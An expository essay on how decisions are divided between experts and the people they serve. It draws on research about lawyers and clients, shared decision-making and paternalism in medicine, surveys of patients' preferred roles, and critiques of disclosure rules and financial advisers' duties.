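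Researchers know less about conversations between lawyers and clients than about those between doctors and patients. *Obstacles to the Study of Lawyer-Client Interaction* contrasts the "myriad studies" of doctors and patients with the handful on lawyers and clients. One of the closest studies is Austin Sarat and William Felstiner's *Divorce Lawyers and Their Clients* (1995). They followed one side of 40 divorce cases in Massachusetts and California and recorded 115 meetings between lawyers and clients. Clients often wanted to talk about who was to blame for the failure of the marriage, and some wanted a court to say who was at fault. The lawyers steered them towards property, money and settlement, and warned them that judges were unpredictable.

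Much of this was probably good advice, since a divorce court could rarely give those clients the vindication they wanted. But it shows how a lawyer can change a client's goals while explaining how courts work. Sarat and Felstiner found that clients also had influence. They resisted, delayed and returned to subjects their lawyers had dropped, so neither side was simply in charge. Because the study covered only 40 cases, it is better evidence of how such influence works than of how common it is.

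### Whether clients do better by leaving it to the lawyer

The strongest practical argument for the division is that a lawyer will get a better result if the client doesn't interfere. Douglas Rosenthal, a lawyer and social scientist, tested this in a 1974 study of personal-injury claims. In *Evaluating the Competence of Lawyers*, he explains that he interviewed a random sample of 60 Manhattan residents who had each recovered at least $2,000. He then gave five experts, including lawyers and insurance agents, a fact sheet on each claim, covering details such as the injury, the medical bills and the strength of the case. The experts estimated what each claim was worth without knowing what the client had received. In 44 of 57 cases (77%), the client had received less than the experts' average estimate.

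Rosenthal found in *Lawyer and Client* that clients who took an active part in their cases did significantly better than passive ones, according to the publisher's summary. This counts against the idea that active clients generally spoil their own cases, but it does not prove that taking part caused the better results, because Rosenthal did not assign clients to be active or passive. Active clients may have been more confident, or may have chosen better lawyers. The sample was also small, and the experts who judged each claim worked from a summary. Rosenthal also found no consistent link between how satisfied clients were and how well their lawyers had done, so a client who leaves everything to his lawyer may not notice if she does a bad job.

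Clients do not always decide well either, even on matters that are formally theirs. In *Let's Not Make a Deal* (2008), Randall Kiser, Martin Asher and Blakeley McShane examined 2,054 California civil cases in which the parties rejected settlement offers and went to trial or arbitration. They counted a refusal as an error if the party ended up no better off than under the rejected offer. Plaintiffs made this error in 61% of cases, at an average cost of about $43,000. Defendants made it in 24%, but it cost them about $1.1 million on average.

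Some of these refusals were probably reasonable gambles. A plaintiff who turns down $50,000 for a 40% chance of $200,000 will usually get nothing, although the gamble is worth $80,000 on average. Other plaintiffs may have wanted a public hearing more than the money. The figures also do not separate the client's wishes from the lawyer's advice. The client decides whether to settle, but he usually relies on his lawyer to estimate what would happen at trial, and a bad estimate can lead him to refuse an offer he would otherwise have taken.

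Rosenthal thought lawyer and client should choose the strategy together. As late as 1965, a Wisconsin bar pamphlet told lawyers not to bother explaining their reasoning, because clients would feel more secure with simple instructions. Under Rosenthal's proposal, the lawyer would set out the possible approaches with their likely benefits and drawbacks, and say which she preferred. The client would then choose one or explicitly leave the choice to her. Many clients would probably leave it to her. She would then run their cases much as before, but with a better idea of what they wanted to avoid.

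## The view that expert and patient should decide together

Shared decision-making is the medical version of Rosenthal's proposal for lawyers. The doctor explains the options, as under informed consent, but also helps the patient weigh them.

Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997) complained in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter* that people used the phrase "shared decision-making" loosely, 15 years after it first appeared. They were writing about life-threatening illnesses with several possible treatments whose outcomes were very uncertain. On their account, a doctor and patient share a decision if both take part, both give information, both try to agree on a treatment, and they succeed. A surgeon who explains every option well and then waits for an answer may have obtained valid consent, but she has not shared the decision, because she took no part in weighing the options.

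Charles and colleagues contrast this with two other ways of deciding. *Clinical Decision Making and Outcome in Routine Care*, a study protocol, summarises the differences:

| | Paternalistic | Shared | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives information | Doctor, the minimum needed for consent | Doctor and patient | Doctor, everything needed to decide |
| Who weighs the options | Doctor, perhaps with other doctors | Doctor and patient, perhaps with others | Patient, perhaps with others |
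| Who decides | Doctor | Doctor and patient | Patient |

Real consultations often mix these three approaches. In a later paper, *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter*, Charles and colleagues added approaches that lie between them and pointed out that a doctor may switch from one to another during a consultation.

### Four doctors and one patient

Emanuel and Emanuel (1992), in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, imagine how four doctors would speak to the same patient, a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5 cm breast tumour that has not reached her lymph nodes. She recently divorced and has gone back to work to support herself. Her chance of survival is the same whether she has the breast removed or keeps it and has radiation. She must also decide whether to have chemotherapy, on which the studies of the time disagreed.

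The paternalistic doctor tells the patient that radiation is better because it spares the breast, and he has already asked a radiation therapist to see her. He also wants her to have chemotherapy, since "a few months of hardship now are worth the potential added years". He presents this judgement about her life as if it were a medical finding.

The informative doctor tells her that about 80% of women survive ten years with either treatment, and that the tumour comes back in the breast in 30–40% of cases without radiation. He describes the conflicting studies of chemotherapy, mentions a trial she could join and offers to answer questions. He does not recommend anything, because he assumes she knows what she wants and lacks only the facts.

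The interpretive doctor gives the patient much the same facts, then asks about her wishes, which conflict. He suggests that she wants to fight the cancer but also needs a healthy self-image and time outside the hospital. Radiation would fit these wishes, but months of chemotherapy for a doubtful benefit would not. He asks whether he has understood her and offers to talk again in a few days.

The deliberative doctor also asks about her values, but he is willing to argue about them. He urges her to join the chemotherapy trial, partly because its patients are monitored closely and because she would be helping women who get the disease later, as women in earlier trials helped her. He adds that he is not involved in the trial.

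Three of these doctors give advice about chemotherapy. One advises the patient to have it, another to skip it, and the third to join a trial. They agree on the medical facts, so their advice differs because of how each doctor treats her values.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. They argue that people expect a good doctor to urge them to stop smoking, which means trying to change what a patient values. They concede that doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against other things in life, and that patients come for treatment and may not want a moral discussion. They also thought that "shared decision making", as its advocates then described it, was the informative model under a new label, because the doctor supplied facts, the patient supplied values, and the patient's values settled the matter. The four conditions that Charles and colleagues set out five years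 later partly meet this objection, since they require the doctor to help weigh the options. Most descriptions of shared decision-making since then come closest to the interpretive model.

### What the doctor says at each step

In *Shared Decision Making* (2012), Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues turned these principles into three steps that a busy doctor could remember: choice talk, option talk and decision talk. In *A three-talk model for shared decision making* (2017), Elwyn, Durand and colleagues renamed the first step "team talk", because "choice talk" sounded too much like "option talk" and because some patients who learn they have a choice fear that the doctor is leaving them to make it alone.

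In team talk, the doctor explains that there is more than one reasonable treatment, offers support and asks about the patient's goals. She might say, "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best". A man with an enlarged prostate may expect her to tell him whether he needs an operation, so he first has to learn that waiting is also a reasonable option.

In option talk, the doctor compares the treatments and their harms and benefits, perhaps using a one-page summary, and watches how the patient reacts. If he goes quiet when she mentions ejaculation, she has learned something he might not have told her if she had asked.

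In decision talk, the clinician says something like "Tell me what matters most to you for this decision", and she and the patient work towards a choice. The steps need not happen in order or on one day. The patient may want to go home, talk to his wife, and come back with new questions about the options.

In the 2017 survey of 316 doctors, 67% found the model easy to understand and 59% thought it could help in practice. Patients had less influence on the model. Only seven of the 153 people who completed an earlier survey about its wording described themselves as patients. *From consultation to choice*, a 2026 study of women with gynaecological cancer, still describes shared decision-making in terms of the three steps and expects a further revision soon.

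### Diagnosing what a patient wants

Patients often ask their doctor what they should do. To answer well, the doctor needs some idea of what the patient would choose if fully informed. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) calls the doctor's inference about this a preference diagnosis. The doctor has to infer it because practically no patient is fully informed.

Doctors, they say, tend to think of treatment as a function of the diagnosis:

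T = f(D)

They propose instead:

T = f(D<sub>M</sub>, D<sub>P</sub>)

Here D<sub>M</sub> is the medical diagnosis and D<sub>P</sub> the preference diagnosis. Mulley and colleagues suggest treating the two as about equally important. That seems right for early breast cancer or an enlarged prostate, but too strong for a broken hip, where nearly everyone wants the same thing.

They describe two women who both had unnecessary breast surgery. Linda, 58, had her operation because someone had mixed up the biopsy results, and she did not have cancer. Her hospital opened an investigation and she considered suing. Susan, 78, had heart failure and did have cancer, and her surgeon pressed her to have a mastectomy. Afterwards she met a friend of the same age who had chosen hormone therapy, reasoning that something else would probably kill her before the cancer did any harm. Susan realised she would have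 chosen the same, but she told nobody, so her surgeon never learned of the mistake. This silence is why the same authors called their summary for doctors *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012). They think such mistakes are common.

The first of the three steps in their method is detachment. The doctor should not ask what she would do herself or what she would tell her own mother, because the patient may weigh the outcomes differently. She should also beware of favouring the operation she performs.

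Next she makes a provisional diagnosis from data, perhaps before she meets the patient. She could look at what other people with the disease say matters most to them, at the choices of unusually well-informed patients, such as doctors who fall ill, or at the patient's own records, which might show that he dislikes experimental treatments. Hardly any of these data existed in 2012, and even good data would describe only the average patient.

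In the last step, the expert talks with the patient and revises her guess about what he wants as he learns more and reacts. If he then asks for a recommendation, she checks that she has understood his priorities, gives one and asks whether it feels right to him. If she is still unsure what he wants, she should say so and ask more. If he chooses something that seems to conflict with his priorities, she should point this out and encourage him to think again.

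### An example with numbers

The formula says that treatment depends on both diagnoses, but not how to combine them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that surgery relieves a man's symptoms 80% of the time, against 40% for waiting. It also causes sexual dysfunction 30% of the time, against 5% for waiting. Let R be how much he values relief and H how much he minds sexual dysfunction, and assume that the two simply add up:

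Value of surgery = 0.80R − 0.30H

Value of waiting = 0.40R − 0.05H

Surgery raises the chance of relief by 40 percentage points and the chance of harm by 25. If R is how good the relief would be and H is how bad the harm would be, surgery is better only if 0.40R is greater than 0.25H, or H is less than 1.6 times R.

Two men with identical prostates can fall on opposite sides of that line, even if R is 1 for both. The first man minds sexual dysfunction half as much as he values relief, so surgery is worth 0.65 to him and waiting 0.375. The second minds it twice as much as he values relief, so surgery is worth 0.20 to him and waiting 0.30, and he should wait.

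Suppose the second man knows his own preferences but wrongly believes that surgery causes sexual dysfunction only 10% of the time. By his estimate, surgery is worth 0.60, so he asks for it. His urologist knows the true figure but assumes his preferences are like the first man's, so she also recommends surgery, and they agree on the wrong treatment.

The best argument for deciding together is that the doctor knows the probabilities, the patient knows how much he minds each outcome, and neither can work out the answer without the other's knowledge. Gafni, Charles and Whelan, in *The physician–patient encounter*, describe two ways to combine the two kinds of knowledge. The doctor can decide as the patient's perfect agent, which works only if she learns his preferences, or she can pass on her knowledge and let him decide, which works only if he understands it. When they share the decision, each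 tells the other what they know and may catch the other's mistakes. If the urologist had said "30%" aloud, the man would probably have objected.

Doctors can miss a good option when they know the medical facts but not what the patient values. *The Ethical Implications of Shared Medical Decision Making* (Shahar, 2021) cites research on cancer of the larynx in which some patients would have preferred radiation, which their doctors had not originally offered, to surgery. These patients would have accepted a slightly lower chance of surviving five years to keep their voice.

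Shahar, however, doubts that talking is enough, because someone still has to combine the probabilities with the preferences, and neither doctors nor patients do this reliably in their heads. He thinks leaving patients to do it alone in the name of informed consent is even worse than paternalism. He would have a computer do the calculation. The doctor would choose the right model for the disease, check the patient's stated preferences, explain the result and vary the numbers to see whether the advice changed. He has a point, since the example above has only two outcomes, while the 1988 prostate model had 17 states of health. But the computer would still need a figure for H, and the patient may not have one.

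### Preferences that form during the conversation

The example assumes that H is already in the man's head and the doctor only has to find it out. Often it isn't there yet. He may never have thought about how much he would mind impotence, and may work out an answer only because she asks.

Emanuel and Emanuel describe a 65-year-old woman with leukaemia who had firmly decided against more chemotherapy if the disease came back. It came back a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, and she no longer knew what she wanted. Her doctor could not discover her preference by asking more carefully, because she had not yet formed one. They add that people have "second order desires", desires about their own desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes, and it is not obvious which desire his doctor should respect.

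People also misjudge how they would feel. Epstein, who studies how doctors and patients talk, gives the example of a colostomy in an interview for *Physician-patient collaboration strategies*. After this operation, stool leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen. He says that a year later, people with a colostomy are as happy as people without one, because the operation saved their lives. He thinks doctors should help patients imagine such futures. But he and his co-author ask how a doctor can know whether a preference is stable or shallow, and what it would mean to help a patient construct one.

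This is a serious problem for preference diagnosis, because if the conversation helps to create the preference, the doctor is partly producing what she claims to be diagnosing. A tired and frightened patient may accept her account of his values because it sounds plausible. Emanuel and Emanuel worry that the interpretive doctor can slide into paternalism this way without noticing. Mulley and colleagues can reply that the right answer is whatever the patient would choose if fully informed. But a doctor could fully inform him in more than one way, and what he wants might depend on which way she chose.

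The objection is weaker when a patient's preference predates the consultation, as with a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. Time helps patients who are less settled. Elwyn and colleagues expect people to move from an initial preference to an informed one, partly by talking to family and friends outside the clinic. If a patient still wants the same thing a week later, after talking to people with no stake in the operation, the doctor has better reason to think the preference is his own. Informed consent does not avoid the problem either, because a patient who decides alone after an explanation may also be forming his preferences as he listens.

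### Who decides when they disagree

Suppose the urologist and her patient understand each other well, but she still thinks he should have surgery and he still wants to wait. Agreement is one of Charles and colleagues' four conditions for a shared decision, so this isn't one, but somebody has to decide whether to operate. Two years after their first paper, in *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?* (1999), they were still asking what the partners share, and to what degree.

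A doctor and patient can agree on a treatment without both thinking it best. Charles and colleagues accept that a doctor may endorse a treatment she considers second best, as part of a negotiated settlement in which the patient's views count. A patient can make the same kind of concession, and he may have less power to bargain because he is ill and will need this doctor again. If the consultation is supposed to end in agreement, he may be the one who gives way.

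Some philosophers therefore separate sharing the discussion from sharing the decision. Doctor and patient can weigh the options together, and then the patient, or even the doctor, can make the final decision. Most advocates would leave it to the patient, at least among the treatments that the doctor is willing to provide. This position is clear and fits the law. It also brings shared decision-making back towards informed consent, which is roughly what Emanuel and Emanuel had complained about, though with a much better conversation beforehand.

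Cave (2019), in *Selecting Treatment Options and Choosing Between them*, examines how far patients in England and Wales can demand treatment from the health service. Cave argues that a patient's values are relevant to drawing up the list of options as well as to choosing from it. If so, a urologist should ask her patient what matters to him before she decides which operations to mention.

Some patients want to know their options but would rather not make the final decision or carry the whole responsibility for it. Elwyn and colleagues think a doctor can respect that and still share the decision. The doctor then has to choose for the patient, who depends on her having identified his preferences correctly.

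## The view that the expert should sometimes decide or steer

Hardly anyone still defends the Hippocratic practice of concealing most things from patients. Modern defenders of paternalism usually accept patients' own goals but argue that patients are often bad at pursuing them, so an expert may do better. A different argument starts from the fact that many patients would rather not decide. Writers sometimes conflate the two arguments, but deciding for a patient at his request is very different from deciding for him because the doctor expects him to choose badly.

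### Soft paternalism, hard paternalism and nudges

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for treating someone paternalistically. The act must interfere with his liberty or autonomy, he must not have consented to it, and the only reason for it must be a belief that it will do him good. Hiding a diagnosis can count as paternalism even if the patient never finds out, since he can't consent to something he doesn't know about.

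John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. In one encyclopedia's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. Soft paternalists would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, they would let him, even if he means to kill himself. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes right to stop him anyway. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that Feinberg, a philosopher who defended the soft position, would allow interference only with choices that are less than "substantially voluntary".

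Paternalists also disagree about whether to correct people's ends or only their means. "Weak" paternalists, who correct only means, would make a driver wear his seatbelt if he cares more about safety than convenience, because leaving it off is a bad choice by his own standards. They would let a motorcyclist ride without a helmet if he would rather feel the wind in his hair, since he may be choosing well by his. "Strong" paternalists would make him wear the helmet too, because they think his priorities are mistaken.

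A nudge is a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose, without removing any option or significantly changing its cost. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, call it libertarian paternalism. They want to nudge people only towards goals those people already have, and they point out that any way of arranging the options will influence somebody.

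*Beneficent Persuasion* (Swindell, McGuire and Halpern, 2010) mentions a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. She refuses warfarin, which prevents clots, because she fears it will cause bleeding in her brain. A stroke from a clot is the greater risk, and a soft paternalist would make sure she knew this before accepting her refusal. A nudger might describe the strokes that warfarin prevents before mentioning the bleeding. A hard paternalist would, at least sometimes, give her the drug anyway.

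### The argument from bias

The philosopher Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), would pull a man's arm away if he were about to drink antifreeze, thought it was a sports drink and wouldn't believe a warning. She thinks similar situations are common in ordinary life. People respect each other's choices because they assume that each person reasons well about his own life, but psychologists have found that people often don't, and that giving them the facts doesn't reliably help. Conly would ban cigarettes. About 20% of American adults still smoked when she was writing, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't.

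Conly also doubts that anyone can separate soft from hard paternalism. Many motorcyclists who ride without helmets have heard that they are more likely to be badly injured but have never vividly imagined it, so they "sort of know", as Conly puts it. If that doesn't count as being informed, soft paternalism permits a great deal of intervention. She thinks there is no natural boundary between the two, and that the only test is whether an intervention does more good than harm, counting the psychological burden on the people it restricts. She rejects nudging because it manipulates people and still leaves them free to smoke.

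This argument gives doctors less power than it might seem to. Conly wants an elected government to pass laws, not individuals to correct each other. Because everyone has these biases, she says, they don't justify giving one group power over another. Her closest medical example is the prescription, which a patient needs however much he has read about his illness. But a prescription rule only lets a doctor withhold a drug, not make a patient take it.

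Swindell and colleagues argue that doctors should sometimes steer patients' choices. They accept that patients know their own values best, but deny that patients therefore choose in line with them. In one example, a pregnant doctor does much research and decides against amniocentesis, a somewhat risky test of the fluid around the fetus. Then she sees a baby with a chromosomal abnormality in the waiting room and changes her mind. They think her own doctor should point to all the healthy children there. They also suggest booking screening tests by default and letting smokers see patients on ventilators.

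Swindell and colleagues' advice on numbers is more troubling. They recommend relative figures for mammography, when the patient ought to have it, and absolute figures for the full-body scans that healthy people sometimes request. If screening reduces deaths from a cancer from 5 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, the relative reduction is 20%, but the absolute reduction is only 0.1 percentage points. Both figures are true, but a woman who hears only "20%" may well overestimate the benefit. They say persuasion often enhances autonomy, but it is hard to see how this kind does.

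Swindell and colleagues limit persuasion to cases where one option clearly serves the patient's goals. When the choice depends on conflicting values, a doctor should only warn the patient that a bias may be affecting the decision. They give the example of a dialysis patient who has lost a leg and whose partner has left her. She wants to stop treatment because she thinks she will never recover from these losses. Her doctor should tell her that people tend to overestimate how long such misery lasts, and then leave the decision to her. They admit that clear-cut cases may be rare, and a man choosing between prostate operations would not be one of them.

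It can also be hard to tell a bias from a value. They classify the warfarin patient's fear as omission bias, a preference for harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action. But she might say that she would blame herself for a bleed caused by a pill she had chosen to take, and not for a clot. This view is unusual, but doctors have no expertise that shows it is wrong.

### Patients who would rather not decide

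Carl Schneider, a law professor, argues in *The Practice of Autonomy* that bioethicists have misjudged what sick people want. *The Life of the Sick Person* (Schneider, 1998), an excerpt from the book, collects patients' own accounts. Many were exhausted, including a man with cancer who could not read a newspaper for more than 15 minutes. Others dreaded being to blame if things went wrong, or found medicine boring. The writer Wilfrid Sheed wanted his doctors to tell him what to do and then talk about baseball. After a stroke, the choreographer Agnes de Mille wanted to save her energy for surviving, and wrote that "the dreadful possibilities were entirely the doctors business".

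Even patients with medical training could be reluctant to learn about their own illness. One doctor with cancer was terrified of reading his own chart, and another could easily have looked at his own X-rays but never did.

These accounts show why a reasonable person might not want to decide, but people who write memoirs about their illnesses are not a random sample. One of the accounts also complicates Schneider's case. The novelist Reynolds Price, who had cancer of the spinal cord, recalled that pain and drugs had made him "dangerously passive", so that looking for other treatments was unthinkable. A patient in that state may leave everything to his doctors without really choosing to.

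### What surveys find

In the 2002 General Social Survey (the *docdecid* question), 52% of 2,765 American adults agreed that they preferred to leave decisions about their medical care to their doctor, but 96% of people in the survey wanted their doctor to offer them choices and ask their opinion. Many of the 52% did not feel strongly. Only 394 people strongly agreed, while 562 strongly disagreed.

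English answers are just as divided. In *General healthcare preferences for people aged 50 and over in England*, Steel, Zaninotto and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,913 answers from 2016–17 on a scale from 0 (making the final decision oneself) to 10 (leaving all decisions to the doctor). The average was 5.2, and answers were spread fairly evenly across the scale. People with less education scored about 1.5 points higher than the most educated, and people over 75 scored about 0.9 higher than those aged 50 to 64. Women scored 0.7 lower than men. More than a tenth said they didn't know, about twice as many as for any other preference question.

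Many studies use the Control Preferences Scale, on which patients pick a role for themselves in treatment decisions. *Preferred roles in treatment decision making among patients with cancer* pooled six such studies. *The role of medication timing and patient involvement in adherence to treatment* (2025) covers people with high blood pressure, and *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (2026) covers people whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly.

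| Patients | Prefer to decide | Prefer to share | Prefer the doctor to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,491 with cancer | 26% | 49% | 25% |
| 304 with high blood pressure | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 71 with kidney transplants | 48% | 44% | 8% |

Hahlweg, Kriston and colleagues (2020) found in *Cancer patients' preferred and perceived level of involvement in treatment decision-making* that about a third of 4,020 cancer patients in Germany preferred each role. The wish to take part seems to be growing. *A meta-analysis on the role older adults with cancer favour* (2023), which covers 17,197 patients in 33 studies, found a shift towards more active roles over the previous decade, with no difference between people above and below 65.

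A person's answer may also depend on the decision. *Preferred problem solving and decision-making role in fertility treatment* asked 246 women whose IVF had failed about two imaginary situations. Only 2% would leave everything to the doctor in a decision about fertility treatment, but 41% would if they had chest pain. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that people more often want a passive role when researchers ask about decisions in general than about a specific treatment. The American question was general, so its results may overstate how many people would leave a particular decision to their doctor.

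Kraetschmer, Irvine and Deber suggest one reason for such differences in *What Role Do Patients Wish to Play in Treatment Decision Making?* (1996). They separate solving a medical problem, which is a question of fact, from choosing between outcomes, which is a question of value. A patient who says "leave it to the doctor" may mean only that the doctor should solve the medical problem.

### Handing a decision over

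If a patient tells his doctor to choose and she does, she has his consent, so by the encyclopedia's definition she is not being paternalistic. He has used his authority to delegate the decision. In *After Autonomy*, Schneider (2006) criticises "mandatory autonomy", the idea that patients have a duty to make their own medical decisions. If an exhausted patient asked his doctor to decide and she insisted that he choose for himself, she would be overriding his choice to delegate.

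It isn't always clear whether a patient has really handed over a decision. *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients* (2023) surveyed 406 people with chronic diseases in Ethiopian public hospitals, and 83% agreed that the provider should make the important decisions. But 87% said they went along with the provider's advice even when they disagreed. Some may trust their doctors enough to do this, and others may not feel able to object. To hand over a decision about his prostate, a man needs to know that there is more than one reasonable option and that he can change his mind.

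Some philosophers argue that consent can also cover interventions we would all agree to if we thought about them beforehand, such as briefly restraining a suicidal person to find out whether he is depressed. This is a good argument for a short delay but a poor one for choosing someone's cancer treatment, because people would agree to very different treatments.

Surveys can't replace asking each patient what role they want, either. A doctor who assumed that every patient wanted her to decide would be wrong about nearly half of the Americans in the 2002 survey. In the pooled cancer studies, 25% of patients wanted the doctor to decide, but 36% said the doctor had decided. The review of 44 studies found that about 60% of patients got the role they wanted, and that most of those who didn't had wanted more say. In *Clinical decision-making*, a survey of American doctors, only 14% of 1,043 preferred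 to decide alone, while 75% preferred to share decisions with patients, and 91% of those who preferred sharing thought they already did.

Even patients who want the doctor to decide may like to take part in the discussion. In a study of 5,315 patients, reported in *Most Cancer Patients Prefer Shared Decision Making*, patients rated their care more highly when they had shared the decision, including those who had wanted a less active role. Sharing may not be the cause of the higher ratings, since doctors who share decisions may also be kinder or explain things better.

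### Objections to letting experts override or steer

Doctors have biases too, and may earn more from one treatment than another. Swindell and colleagues acknowledge the biases but reply that patients already have to trust doctors to put them first. But consent partly protects patients when that trust is misplaced, and a doctor who steers her patient towards agreeing weakens that protection.

Doctors also rarely learn when they have misjudged what a patient values. Susan regretted her mastectomy but never told her surgeon, so the surgeon had no reason to treat the next patient differently. The man with the antifreeze, by contrast, would soon be grateful to whoever grabbed his arm.

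Permission to override people is also hard to limit. *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) argues that most opponents of paternalism rely on the distinction between its hard and soft forms, but that this distinction is difficult to draw. Conly takes this difficulty as a reason to allow more paternalism. One could equally conclude that doctors should have very little discretion to override patients, since nobody can say where that discretion would end. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes a practical version of this objection, which is that allowing paternalism may do more harm over time than strictly forbidding it, even if some individual interventions would help.

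Mill had another objection, which would apply even to a doctor who never made mistakes. He thought a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is best in itself. Conly would reply that having lived in his own way does little to console someone dying of lung cancer.

Her own proposal partly avoids the practical objections, because voters can read a smoking ban, argue about it and repeal it. A woman whose doctor told her only the relative reduction in risk from mammography can't object in the same way, because she doesn't know that the doctor left out the absolute reduction.

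## The view that duties on the expert protect clients better than consent

One remedy for selective figures about mammography would be a law requiring doctors to give both. Legislators have written many such laws, for medicine, mortgages, investments and much else. Sceptics about consent think these laws mostly fail, and would regulate what experts do more than what they say.

### Why telling people more may not help

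The most sweeping version of this argument comes from the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who also wrote about patients who would rather not decide. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of their book, describes a passage in which they imagine a man who reads every disclosure he encounters in a day. He has to pause the television to read the small print in an advertisement, and breakfast is tedious.

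Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, blame three groups. Lawmakers like disclosure because it looks like action and costs the government almost nothing. The firms and professionals who must disclose have little reason to do it well. The people who receive the disclosure have to read it, understand it and apply it to their own decision, and most give up before they finish. A borrower who could understand one clear page about a mortgage still gets all the other pages that come with it. Similarly, many patients sign medical consent forms without understanding them.

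Ben-Shahar (2014), in a post that shares the book's title, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, rejects the usual answer of writing simpler forms. He writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". One possible harm is that a legislature may think it has dealt with a problem by requiring a form. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider tell policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then look for responses that would help. This is sensible, but policymakers still have to do most of the work of identifying those problems and responses.

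The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that they overreach and ignore many situations where disclosure seems to work. Disclosure can work even if hardly anyone reads it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, note that when health and safety disclosures do good, they more often change the discloser's behaviour than the public's. For example, a hospital that must publish its infection rate may try harder to lower it.

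The critique also applies less well to a doctor's conversation with one patient than to small print. Nadine Montgomery had too little information, not too much. She did not know the risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, and her own obstetrician thought that knowing it would have changed her decision.

### Consent as a waiver

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) keeps consent but argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that it provides only limited justification for what experts do. People consent to something as they understand it from a description, and they may not consent to it under another, equally true description. Someone may agree to give blood for medical research and still object to a company storing his DNA for thirty years, even if the research involves that storage. A longer consent form would cover more descriptions but could not cover them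 all.

In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill deny that more specific consent is always ethically better. They treat consent as a way to waive particular duties that others have. A man who agrees to prostate surgery waives his surgeon's duty not to cut him, but only for that operation. She still has to be competent and honest, because he has not waived those duties. On this account, the duties he hasn't waived protect him more than his consent does.

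O'Neill cares more about whether experts deserve trust than about whether they have it, since a patient who trusts a bad doctor is worse off than one who is suspicious. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, she examines audits and openness as ways to make experts more trustworthy. She also discusses the "Cassandra problem", named after the prophet in Greek myth who told the truth but was never believed. Experts may become more reliable without the public noticing, so patients still need a way to tell good doctors from bad ones.

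### What financial advisers owe their clients

Financial advice is a good test of the view because regulators have written down the duties and much of the result can be measured in money. Suppose a client has $50,000 to invest for retirement, and his adviser can offer two funds with similar holdings. One charges 2.5% a year and pays her a commission, while the other charges 1% and pays her nothing. If both earn 6% a year before charges, after 20 years he will have about $99,500 in the first fund or $132,700 in the second.

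A basic suitability rule requires only that an investment fit the client's circumstances and tolerance for risk, and both funds would meet it. American brokers worked under a rule like this until June 2020, when Regulation Best Interest replaced it for ordinary customers. A broker must now act in the customer's best interest when she makes a recommendation, and may not put her own interest first. She has to consider cost, so she would need a good reason to recommend the more expensive fund. Her firm must also end contests that reward staff for selling particular securities within a limited period.

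Under American law, investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which the U.S. Supreme Court read into the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 in a 1963 case. This duty of care and loyalty applies throughout the relationship, whereas a broker's duty applies mostly when he makes a recommendation. But an adviser may keep a conflict of interest if she discloses it fully and the client gives informed consent. The fiduciary duty, which is supposed to be the stronger protection, therefore relies partly on the disclosure that sceptics distrust.

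European Union rules also use the word "suitability" but require more than the old American rule did. An adviser must ask about the client's knowledge, finances, goals and ability to bear losses, explain in writing why the advice suits the client, and consider whether a cheaper or simpler product would do. Advisers who call themselves independent may not keep commissions, but others may if the commission improves the service.

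Britain banned commissions on investment advice in 2013. Its Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. They must offer fair value, test whether customers understand what they receive, and monitor the results. The Consumer Duty comes closest to what the sceptics want because a firm cannot comply just by sending out accurate documents.

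The United States has found it harder to extend the stricter duty. The Department of Labor issued a rule in 2016 to make fiduciaries of more people who advise on retirement savings, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. Judges in Texas blocked a replacement in 2024 before it took effect.

### When an adviser admits a conflict of interest

An adviser might tell her client that she earns a commission on the more expensive fund. He could then discount her advice or go elsewhere, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that such disclosure can leave clients worse off.

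The researchers asked "estimators" to guess the value of jars of coins and paid them for accuracy. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. "Advisers" could examine it closely, knew that every jar held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value in writing. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate guesses by the estimators and others for high ones, which gave the second group a conflict of interest. Half of the estimators with conflicted advisers saw a note about the conflict under the suggestion. Cain's dissertation gives the figures for 147 students. The jars held $18.16 on average.

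| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount above the adviser's own private estimate | less than $1 | $3.32 | more than $7 |

Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when the estimator knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. These estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to make up for the exaggeration, so they earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict, and their advisers earned more.

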